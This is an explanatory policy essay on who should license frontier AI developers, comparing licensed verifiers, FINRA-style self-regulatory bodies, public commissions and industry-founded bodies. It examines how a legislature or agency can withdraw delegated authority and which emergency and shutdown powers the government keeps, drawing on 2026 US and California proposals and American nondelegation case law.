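# Delegating the licensing of frontier AI developers to small bodies, and taking the authority back

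## What is delegated, to whom, and what it means to take it back

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use, their revenue or their spending. For several years governments, researchers and the companies themselves have argued about who should judge whether such a firm manages its risks well enough to go on training and releasing models. An ordinary government agency could do this, or a small expert body, such as a panel, a commission or a private organisation, could do it on authority granted by someone else.

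The principal is the party that grants the authority. It may be a legislature, a ministry or agency, or a group of firms that founds a private body. The delegated body is the one that receives the authority. Often a public agency sits between the two and supervises the delegated body by approving it, checking its work and, if necessary, overruling it. The principal normally keeps a right to take the authority back. A statute can establish that right in a sentence or two, but it is much less certain that anyone could use it once the delegated body had gone wrong. Much of the difficulty in designing a delegation is in making that right usable.

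### What "licensing" covers

People use the word for at least six powers, and a legislature can give away any of them while keeping the rest.

Setting standards means deciding what counts as safe enough. China's standard for generative AI services is unusually concrete. As Hadfield and Clark (2023) describe it in *Regulatory Markets*, a developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. By contrast, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 leaves nearly every important decision to the company, which chooses its own AI objectives, such as fairness, and documents how it pursues them.

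Testing means measuring a particular model or company against the standard, for instance by having specialists try to get the model to produce dangerous output. A certifier goes further and signs an opinion that the model or company meets the standard. Certification constrains a developer only when a statute, an insurer or a customer requires it.

The remaining powers are binding. They include granting, refusing and suspending a developer licence, which permits a company to train, use or release a frontier model. Someone, usually a court or tribunal outside the body, must also hear appeals from companies that think a decision was wrong.

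A principal should care which of these it hands over, because some mistakes are harder to undo than others. A supervisor can rewrite a bad standard but may not be able to recall a released model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Meta announced its language model LLaMa in February 2023 and offered access only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites. If a licensing body had approved that release by mistake, dismissing the body would not have repaired the damage.

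### Two levels of permission

Schemes for licensing frontier AI developers can have two levels of permission. The developer needs a licence from a delegated body, and that body needs its own permission to act. The body's permission is its designation, though statutes also call it a licence, a recognition or a registration. Car testing in Britain has the same two levels. An older car needs a pass certificate from a garage before its owner may drive it, and the garage needs authorisation from a government agency before it may test cars.

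Taking back a developer's licence stops one company, whereas taking back a designation stops the overseer and leaves the companies it oversaw operating without supervision unless another body steps in. Ending a designation is called withdrawal here, whatever term the statute uses (revocation and termination are common). A principal can also take milder steps: overrule a single decision, dismiss one member before the term ends (removal), or halt the designation while it investigates (suspension).

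The main American schemes, enacted and proposed, license verifiers rather than developers. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess how well a developer manages its risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill-tracking page, states that no company has to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in the state. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Earlier drafts of SB 813 included a dedicated AI standards and safety commission, but amendments on 24 August removed it, which pleased BSA, the software industry's trade association.

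The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), goes further. It would require large developers to register with the government and the very largest to retain a licensed IVO, as Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. But no company would need a licence to train a model, and the power to suspend a dangerous model in an emergency would stay with the Secretary of Commerce. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), small expert panels would only advise on issuing and revoking IVOs' licences.

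No known jurisdiction has yet let a small delegated body grant or refuse licences to frontier developers. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but not to apply for a licence. China probably comes closest. Companies whose generative AI services could sway public opinion must carry out security assessments and enter a state registry, but the regulator is a central state agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The 2026 proposal for an industry-funded American standards body could change this. The body's review would start out voluntary and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States,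 which would make it a licensing body in practice, even if it were called something else.

### From licensed developers to licensed verifiers

The idea of licensing the overseers is older than most of the AI systems they would oversee. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) first appeared as a preprint in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. Jack Clark co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate companies like his. A law journal published an expanded version of their argument in 2026.

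Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad legal duties into technical requirements fast enough, which they call the technical deficit. Governments therefore leave the detail to industry standards organisations, and this produces a democratic deficit, because many of the details are choices about values. Preventing riverboat boilers from exploding was an uncontroversial goal, but deciding whether a hiring algorithm treats applicants fairly involves such choices. Their example is a standards document on bias in AI systems, which treats bias as a matter of statistical metrics. Elsewhere in the economy, bias is judged under discrimination law by judges, juries and specialist regulators, who answer to the public in ways that a committee of engineers does not.

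Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve those outcomes. Companies must then buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of their choice, and they can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public, because the government sets the level of protection they must achieve to get and keep a licence.

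A company choosing a regulator has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one, and the main thing discouraging leniency is the prospect that a lenient regulator will lose its licence. That threat works only if the government can detect leniency from the results. Car accidents and fraudulent bank transactions provide plenty of results. Frontier AI may provide very few, since a catastrophe that has not happened leaves no rate to compare, so the government must rely on tests of the models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to know.

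In 2023 the debate turned to licensing the developers themselves. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Anderljung and colleagues, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the idea further that year and described three levels of strictness. The mildest was voluntary certification, which they thought would probably be insufficient. A supervisory authority with power to fine would be stricter but would act only after a breach. Licensing would require a company to show compliance first, as airlines, banks and drug makers already do.

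They considered requiring a licence to release a model widely, and perhaps a second one to develop it, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers use their models internally and test them on outsiders well before launch. Similar rules already apply to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, and to certain dangerous pathogens, whose holders in the United States must in most cases register and submit to inspection. But the group thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and worried that imposing it on the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that a regulator short of expertise would depend on the companies for information and so become prone to capture, meaning that it would serve the firms it oversees instead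 of the public.

A licence can attach to a model or to the company that makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a good reason to regulate the company, which is that rules for models usually use training compute as the trigger and so can miss capable small models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill that Newsom vetoed later that month. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI is harder to stay under. A small body can also keep track of ten companies more easily than every model they build, which affects how much work a principal can sensibly delegate.

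The 2023 proposals envisaged a government licence. By 2026 the leading American schemes had moved toward the older idea of having the government approve private verifiers. OpenAI supported this shift, or at least did not object to it. It backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, as well as both California laws. The move to private verifiers changes what withdrawing the authority has to accomplish. If a public agency issues the licences, the legislature can replace its leadership and keep its staff, files and legal powers, but most of these belong to the organisation when a private one does the assessing.

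### Why delegate at all, and why to a small body

The main reason to delegate licensing is that the government lacks qualified staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan write of its "dearth of technical expertise" in this area. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, says the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that private companies employ more and more of them. Frontier developers pay far more than the civil service does. A private body can offer salaries closer to theirs and can hire in weeks.

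Another reason to delegate is speed. A legislature may need years to change a statute, and an agency writing a rule has to publish a draft, take comments and answer them. A panel with authority over its own standards can change a test as soon as its members agree that developers have learned to beat it. Delegation also distances licensing from politics. Elected officials face elections and lobbying by large employers, and a company about to spend billions of dollars on a model wants some assurance that the rules will survive a change of government. A body outside daily politics can give that assurance more credibly than a minister can.

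These are all reasons to delegate, and each is stronger when the body is small. Five people who understand the subject can settle in an afternoon what a large agency would circulate for comment. But a developer or government that wants a favourable decision from a panel of five has to persuade only three people. The same few people may see unreleased models from every major company, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a body with that access would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Few others can do the job, which makes delegation attractive but also makes the members hard to replace.

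### Control and independence

Delegation creates what economists call a principal–agent problem. A principal relies on an agent because the agent knows more or can do more, but that advantage also makes the agent hard to check, and its interests never quite match the principal's. With frontier AI, the problem repeats at each level of delegation. The legislature relies on the supervisor, the supervisor on the delegated body, and the delegated body on what developers choose to show it. Fees can add to the problem. SB 813 lets a verifier accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the result, so a verifier designated by the state may depend on the developer for its income.

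Punishing the agent afterwards is a weaker remedy than it looks, as Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in papers of 1987 and 1989 on how American politicians control agencies. Suppose that policies run along a line from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (very strict). The House of Representatives wants 3, the Senate 5 and the President 8, and together they pass a law at 5. The agency then drifts to 7. The House and Senate would like to pull it back, but the President prefers 7 to 5 and vetoes the correction. Congress still has every legal power it had when it passed the law, but it no longer has the President's support. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast concluded that politicians do better to build control in at the start, through procedures that force an agency to reveal its plans and give affected groups a chance to object before it acts.

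In a 2002 article on delegation in Europe, Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet describe a body's zone of discretion as the powers it has received minus the controls its principals can use to shape or reverse what it does. A right to withdraw those powers is one such control, but it reduces the body's discretion only to the extent that the principals can use it.

The case so far for easy withdrawal does not hold for every kind of delegation, as Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, showed in 2001. When a principal delegates to save effort or obtain expertise, it wants an agent who will do what the principal would have done, so tight control makes sense. But sometimes a principal delegates to make a promise believable. Everyone knows that a government that sets its own interest rates will be tempted to cut them before an election, so the government hands the decision to a central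 bank. The bank works more like a trustee than an agent. If the government could dismiss it as soon as it disliked a decision, nobody would believe the promise.

Delegation in frontier AI usually has both purposes, and they conflict. If the principal can easily withdraw authority, it keeps control, but the body's members learn that an unwelcome decision may end their mandate. A government anxious to beat foreign rivals might want to remove a body that held up a national champion's model. After a serious accident, a frightened government might want to remove a body that had refused to order a general halt on thin evidence. Sometimes the principal will need restraint, though people who worry about capture by industry tend to picture it as the public's defender.

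A designer can reduce the conflict a lot by making the difficulty of withdrawal depend on the reason for it. Withdrawal would be easy when the body has hidden facts or taken money, and hard when the principal merely dislikes the result. Some conflict would remain because somebody still has to decide which of those things has happened, and a principal in a hurry can mistake an unwelcome decision for incompetence.

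### When a power of withdrawal is real

Revocability is effective when four things are true together:

1. The principal has the legal power to withdraw the designation.
2. It learns of the body's failure in time.
3. It has a replacement.
4. It is willing to act.

The principal has the legal power to withdraw authority only if a clause in the statute would survive a challenge in court and an identifiable office can use it. If withdrawal needs a new law, the principal again depends on the House, the Senate and the President, with their positions on the line from 0 to 10.

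How soon counts as "in time" depends on the harm. The standards body under discussion in Washington would see models up to thirty days before release. Under SB 813, a verifier sends its first annual report to the state no sooner than twelve months after its designation. That report may well show that a verifier is badly run, but it would do little about a bad approval made in the second month once the model had been released.

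Replacing a body requires fallback capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal power and access that would let someone else take over the work at once. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, outside evaluators today see frontier models at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, so a successor might be fully staffed but have no access to the models. If a government has licensed several private regulators, as in Hadfield and Clark's market, it can drop one and send its clients to the others. With only one body, withdrawing its designation shuts down the whole system of oversight until another is built.

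Willingness is the hardest of the four to write into law. An official who withdraws a designation admits that the government chose badly, invites a lawsuit, and may delay releases that some of the world's largest companies depend on. Leaving the body in place causes the official no trouble until something goes wrong, and by then the official may have left the job.

Failing any one of these conditions makes the power useless. If a principal had a four-in-five chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, it would meet all four about 41% of the time. In practice the conditions affect each other. A principal with no replacement for the body will hesitate to act, and one that does not expect to act has little reason to look closely. Failures therefore tend to occur together, and a principal that funds a credible replacement may also become more watchful and more willing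 to act.

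## Choosing the kind of body and the powers it receives

The kind of body that receives authority strongly affects how hard that authority is to take back. The American proposals of 2026 fall into four kinds. A government can license several private verifiers, which compete for developers' business. It can recognise a single self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a public supervisor. It can appoint a public commission or a panel of experts. Or the developers can found a body themselves, without government involvement.

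| | Competing licensed verifiers | Supervised SRO | Public commission or panel | Body founded by the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants authority | A public agency, under a statute | The legislature, through a supervisor | The legislature or the voters | The founding firms |
| Who can withdraw it | The agency, one verifier at a time | The supervisor, if the statute allows it; otherwise the legislature | The legislature or the voters | Each firm, by leaving or not paying |
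| Who pays | Developers, directly or through a public fund | Industry, through a compulsory levy | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The founding firms, by choice |
| Powers it holds | Testing, assessing, reporting | Writing rules, examining members, lighter penalties | Anything from advice to licensing | Whatever the firms accept |
| Main argument for | The agency can drop one and keep the rest | It can hire experts and write rules quickly | It answers to the public and can give binding orders | It needs no legislation |
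| Main argument against | Developers may pick lenient verifiers | Industry may capture it, and there is only one | Low pay and political pressure | Nobody outside the industry can correct it |

### Licensed verifiers and public commissions

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most detailed federal scheme for licensed verifiers. An applicant would have to submit a plan that covers the tests it will use, how it will get developers to fix the problems it finds, and how it will keep its methods up to date. Before granting a licence, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a verifier.

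According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, a licensed verifier could see such a developer's unredacted records at any time. The verifier could not block a release itself. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could block a release.

The supervisor can drop one verifier and rely on the others only if the others can do the same tests. A firm good at testing whether a model helps with hacking may know nothing about pathogens, so a market with six verifiers could still have a monopoly in biology. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks that no healthy market exists yet. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, therefore has the government examine every developer at first. Later, the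 government and one accredited verifier would both examine each developer in each of five areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine each developer in each area, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. Work would move to private firms only in areas where the regulator had certified that enough of them were competent. If two reports on the same developer differed markedly, that would prompt a review, so the regulator could notice a lenient verifier before anything goes wrong.

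The problem with fees is harder to solve. ARI would route them through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer. But there are very few developers, which limits how low the cap could go. If five of them bought equal amounts of work from a firm that did nothing else, each would supply a fifth of its income, and any lower cap would force the firm to find other business. The fund may do more good than the cap, because the money would still be there to pay a successor if the government withdrew a verifier's accreditation.

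California has a statute for licensing verifiers but has not yet licensed any. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for designating them under SB 813, so the first designations are unlikely before then.

A California ballot initiative would create a much stronger kind of public body, with powers close to licensing developers. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the California Attorney General's official summary of the measure, describes a commission of seven appointed members with specified expertise. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission would issue, modify or revoke annual certifications for the largest AI companies. It could also delay an expansion of a system's capabilities in limited circumstances, issue emergency orders and certify independent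 evaluators. Fees and assessments on the companies would help pay for the commission.

Taking those powers back could be slow, however. In California, the legislature generally cannot amend or repeal a law that the voters passed unless the voters approve or the law itself allows it. A commission created by initiative might therefore continue even after every elected official in the state had lost confidence in it. A legislature that creates a commission by ordinary statute can abolish it by passing another, if it has the votes.

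Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise a licensing body would need but few of the powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers developers advice based on the institute's three years of testing their models, but the institute does not seek to impose requirements on them. A government takes little risk in creating such a body, since it would have no binding powers to take back, but developers can also ignore the body with little risk.

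A public body may be more capable of doing the full job than the popularity of private verifiers suggests. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that with roughly five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. The usual objection is pay, since good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. ARI suggests giving the body the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory, which would help, though probably not enough to match a frontier developer's offer.

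### The American plans of 2026

The supervised SRO attracted the most attention in Washington. In April 2026 Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had worked in the White House budget office, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

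*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) set out the details in July. Any American company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The SRO's staff would write rules and audit members at every stage, from selecting training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before anyone used them, even inside the company. The SRO could order extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, but the supervisor would decide whether to suspend a released model or impose a large fine. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

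Thomas would build the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Every rule the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) wrote would need the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. It would decide which companies count as frontier developers, because existing ones have an interest in drawing that line to their advantage. A levy on companies that sell computing power, with a minimum and maximum set by statute, would fund the SRO, so no single developer could cut off its funding by refusing to pay.

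In June, three developers published their own plans for federal law. Google adopted the FINRA structure and called its version a "FARO". OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but, as Khan notes, its plan would give CAISI no power to block a release. Anthropic proposed something closer to aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

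In the same month, the companies gained a practical reason to want a regulator. The government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A standing body with published tests would at least have told them in advance what they had to pass.

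Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay in July calling for a standards body under federal oversight, with a board of independent technical experts to review models. Industry would fund the body. He told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

News of a similar government plan came days later. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had explained how the regulator would be funded, which assessments it would make or what the SEC would do. Thomas thought the SEC was a mixed choice because it has more experience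 supervising SROs than any other agency but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The administration circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO for the companies that make the most advanced models. The order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, and by late September the developers had stopped waiting for it. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had already been discussing a body of their own. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight.

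Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). As of 28 September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They were considering well-known people for chief executive but had not set out any enforcement powers.

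The White House then settled for promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to accept independent assessments, and to have a board committee review reports on the company's controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce these commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and continued to oppose federal legislation.

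None of the supervised versions has become law. Thomas's design and Google's FARO remain proposals, the Bessent plan has produced no regulator, and Hassabis's idea survives mainly in the Standards Authority, which lacks the federal oversight proposed in the essay. The FRONTIER Act went to two U.S. House committees the day it was introduced in July, and no later action is recorded.

### Who can leave a voluntary body

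In the first three forms, someone outside the industry can take the authority back. Under the planned Standards Authority, only the companies it would oversee could do so. Any of them could resign, stop paying or decline to submit a model. The Joint Commitment is even easier to abandon, because there is no organisation to resign from.

Suppose three founders equally split the cost of sixty engineers, which is about $60 million a year at Thomas's benchmark of roughly $1 million per engineer. If one founder leaves after a bad test result, the body has to find $20 million from the other two or lose a third of its engineers. They may be reluctant to pay more to police themselves while a competitor is no longer policed.

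Companies also have reason to use this power at the wrong moment. A developer has a lot to gain by leaving a strict body that is about to fail its newest model a week before a rival's launch. It has no reason to leave a lenient one, whose approval is easy to get and makes the developer look responsible. The staff will know this when they write the tests, so they may weaken the standards even if no company threatens to leave.

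Outsiders could give developers more reason to stay. Large customers or insurers might require the body's certificate. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy AI only from developers that meet SRO standards approved by CAISI. He also suggests that the President use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects the developers' cooperation from antitrust suits. If a developer left or the body became lax, the government could then withdraw access to federal contracts or legal protection for the whole arrangement. These steps are weaker than a statute, but the executive could take them while Congress was deadlocked.

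### The case for and against self-regulation

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (2026) that self-regulation should not replace public rules. He accepts that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could do part of the job, but never all of it. His starting question is who gets to decide when and how companies deploy AI models, and he worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

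Some in the industry share that worry. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez competes with those labs, so he has his own reasons to say this. But a cartel could do damage without writing an unfair rule, because a testing requirement that costs every developer the same amount is trivial for the largest and may deter a newcomer.

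Thomas replies that compliance would cost little compared with the computing power needed to train a frontier model, and that new developers would get a vote once they crossed the threshold. The cost argument seems right for a company already spending billions, but it is weaker for one still deciding whether to try. A vote also gives a newcomer little influence if three large members usually agree with each other.

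Thomas concedes more about laxity than defenders of self-regulation usually do. He writes that an SRO left alone would do best to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. He relies on the supervisor to prevent this, since companies would rather draft a rule themselves than have the government do it. He also expects members to want enforcement against their rivals, because any standard costs some developers more than others, so some will always gain from seeing it applied. That may happen, but a handful of companies that meet every month can also learn not to seek enforcement against each other. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the developers as "moving together as one" at the White House in September.

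If the supervisor has to be competent enough to write the rules itself, the SRO may seem unnecessary. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures. But he says Congress has never done this, while it has repeatedly given those advantages to SROs in finance, electricity and horse racing. This is his best argument, and it depends more on how Congress behaves than on anything about AI. A country whose legislature was willing to pay public regulators properly would have less reason to accept it.

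His other argument is that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the board of a private SRO. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. This will appeal to people who remember June's improvised export controls. But it runs into Majone's trade-off, because a board the President cannot dismiss is also harder for a well-meaning government to correct.

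The voluntary versions also have defenders. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves other questions open. This view has some merit, since the commitment is probably better than nothing. It took effect while Congress was making no progress, it covers companies that disagree about almost everything else, and the signatories can revise it as testing improves without waiting years for an amendment.

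Almost none of Thomas's replies to the critics apply to a voluntary body or to the Standards Authority, because the replies depend on compulsory membership, a levy that developers cannot refuse and a supervisor that will act if the SRO does not. A voluntary body has none of these, but it could still be worth having as a place to develop tests, provided that legislators do not treat its existence as a reason to go no further.

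### Powers the principal should keep

A principal needs to be able to stop a dangerous model on its own authority, whatever kind of body it chooses. A delegated body may fail at the same time as the developer it oversees, and replacing the body takes far longer than releasing a model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable danger that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding.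 The two orders in succession could therefore restrict a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to renew.

The developer would usually receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to allow it. It could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

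Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order takes effect immediately but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order stays in force while the court considers the request, but only for a fixed period. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that ARI requires the government to go to court to defend the order, whereas the Act leaves it to the developer to challenge it. ARI's version is harder to abuse against a company that has displeased the White House. But officials would have to assemble substantial evidence of severe harm within three days, which an agency without its own testers would struggle to do.

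The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. The Secretary could act without a referral from a verifier but would still have to write a finding, and the verifier and the developer would have most of the detailed knowledge of the model. If the verifier had been captured or had missed the danger, the Secretary might have nothing to put in the finding. The right to issue emergency orders is much less useful without some capacity to test models independently.

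ARI wants the government to carry out a share of all examinations permanently, in every area of risk, even after private verifiers have taken over most of the work. It expects the government to run short of examiners before it runs short of expertise. Doing some of the work itself keeps the government's examiners in practice, lets them repeat a verifier's tests, and gives them results to compare with the verifier's. This costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and a legislature looking for savings will notice that it is paying to duplicate work that developers already fund. But it is the most direct way to build the capacity the government needs to take over if it withdraws a verifier's authority.

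The government should also keep the power to judge how much safety is enough. ARI would let it delegate checking whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, but never judging whether that framework is good enough, because that judgement shapes the next set of federal standards. The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers assess whether developers' safeguards are adequate, meaning sufficient to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing a possible cure for a disease against a small chance of mass death requires more than technical measurement. Two honest verifiers could test the same model, get the same results and disagree about whether to approve it. A supervisor would then find it hard to show that either had failed, which makes this judgement a poor one to delegate.

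A principal should also decide what happens when no one reaches a decision in time. Khan explains that OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline for evaluating it. The requirement would therefore weaken whenever CAISI was short of staff, even if no one had chosen to weaken it. ARI takes the opposite default when the developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Development or release then stops until they settle the matter. Stopping by default gives the regulator less reason to hurry, and a minor dispute could cost a developer a great deal, but it protects the public during the months between a principal dismissing one body and installing another.

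California has moved toward keeping more power with the state. Governor Newsom's order of September 2026 asked for advice on stationing verifiers inside developers' labs and on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verifier to check continually that it works. Under the recommendations published on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Hadfield, who helped to invent the market for private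 regulators, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

The state does not run the data centres, so if it ordered a shutdown, it would depend on the developer to obey and on a verifier's assurance that the shutdown procedure works. If it had just withdrawn that verifier's designation for careless work, it would have reason to doubt the procedure too, so a second opinion would be worth arranging in advance. An order would also not stop people from running copies of a model whose weights were already public.

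These recommendations need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could still limit them by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent verification or incident reporting. The Act does not list shutdown orders among these. If both the recommendations and the Act became law, California might lose its power to require verifiers but keep its power to shut down a model, at least until a court ruled otherwise.

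## How much control the law requires and how much independence it allows

The law restricts which of these designs a legislature can choose. In the United States, the Constitution limits what powers Congress can give a private body. It also determines who may dismiss the heads of a public body and how Congress can take authority back. European law sets different limits. They most restrict judgments about how much risk is acceptable, which an AI licensing body would make constantly.

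### Private bodies under public supervision

In American law, the private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving a private party governmental power without supervision. The government may use a private party's help if that party works under a public agency with authority over what it does. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two cases about coal.

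In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that bound smaller coal producers to the wages and hours that the largest producers negotiated with their miners. No public official had to approve the terms. The Court also thought that letting businesses regulate their competitors violated due process. A law that let the three biggest AI developers write binding rules for a newcomer would have both faults.

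Congress rewrote the law so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices. A federal commission could approve, reject or change the proposals, and no price was binding until the commission adopted it. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

Much of the recent law comes from court cases about horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private non-profit company, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress modelled the arrangement on FINRA's, so the lawsuits over it are a good guide to how courts might treat a FINRA for AI.

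At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this made the FTC, a public agency, subordinate to the Authority, a private body. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC cancel, add to or change any of the Authority's rules, much as the SEC already could with FINRA's. All three appeals courts that considered the amended law accepted that part of it.

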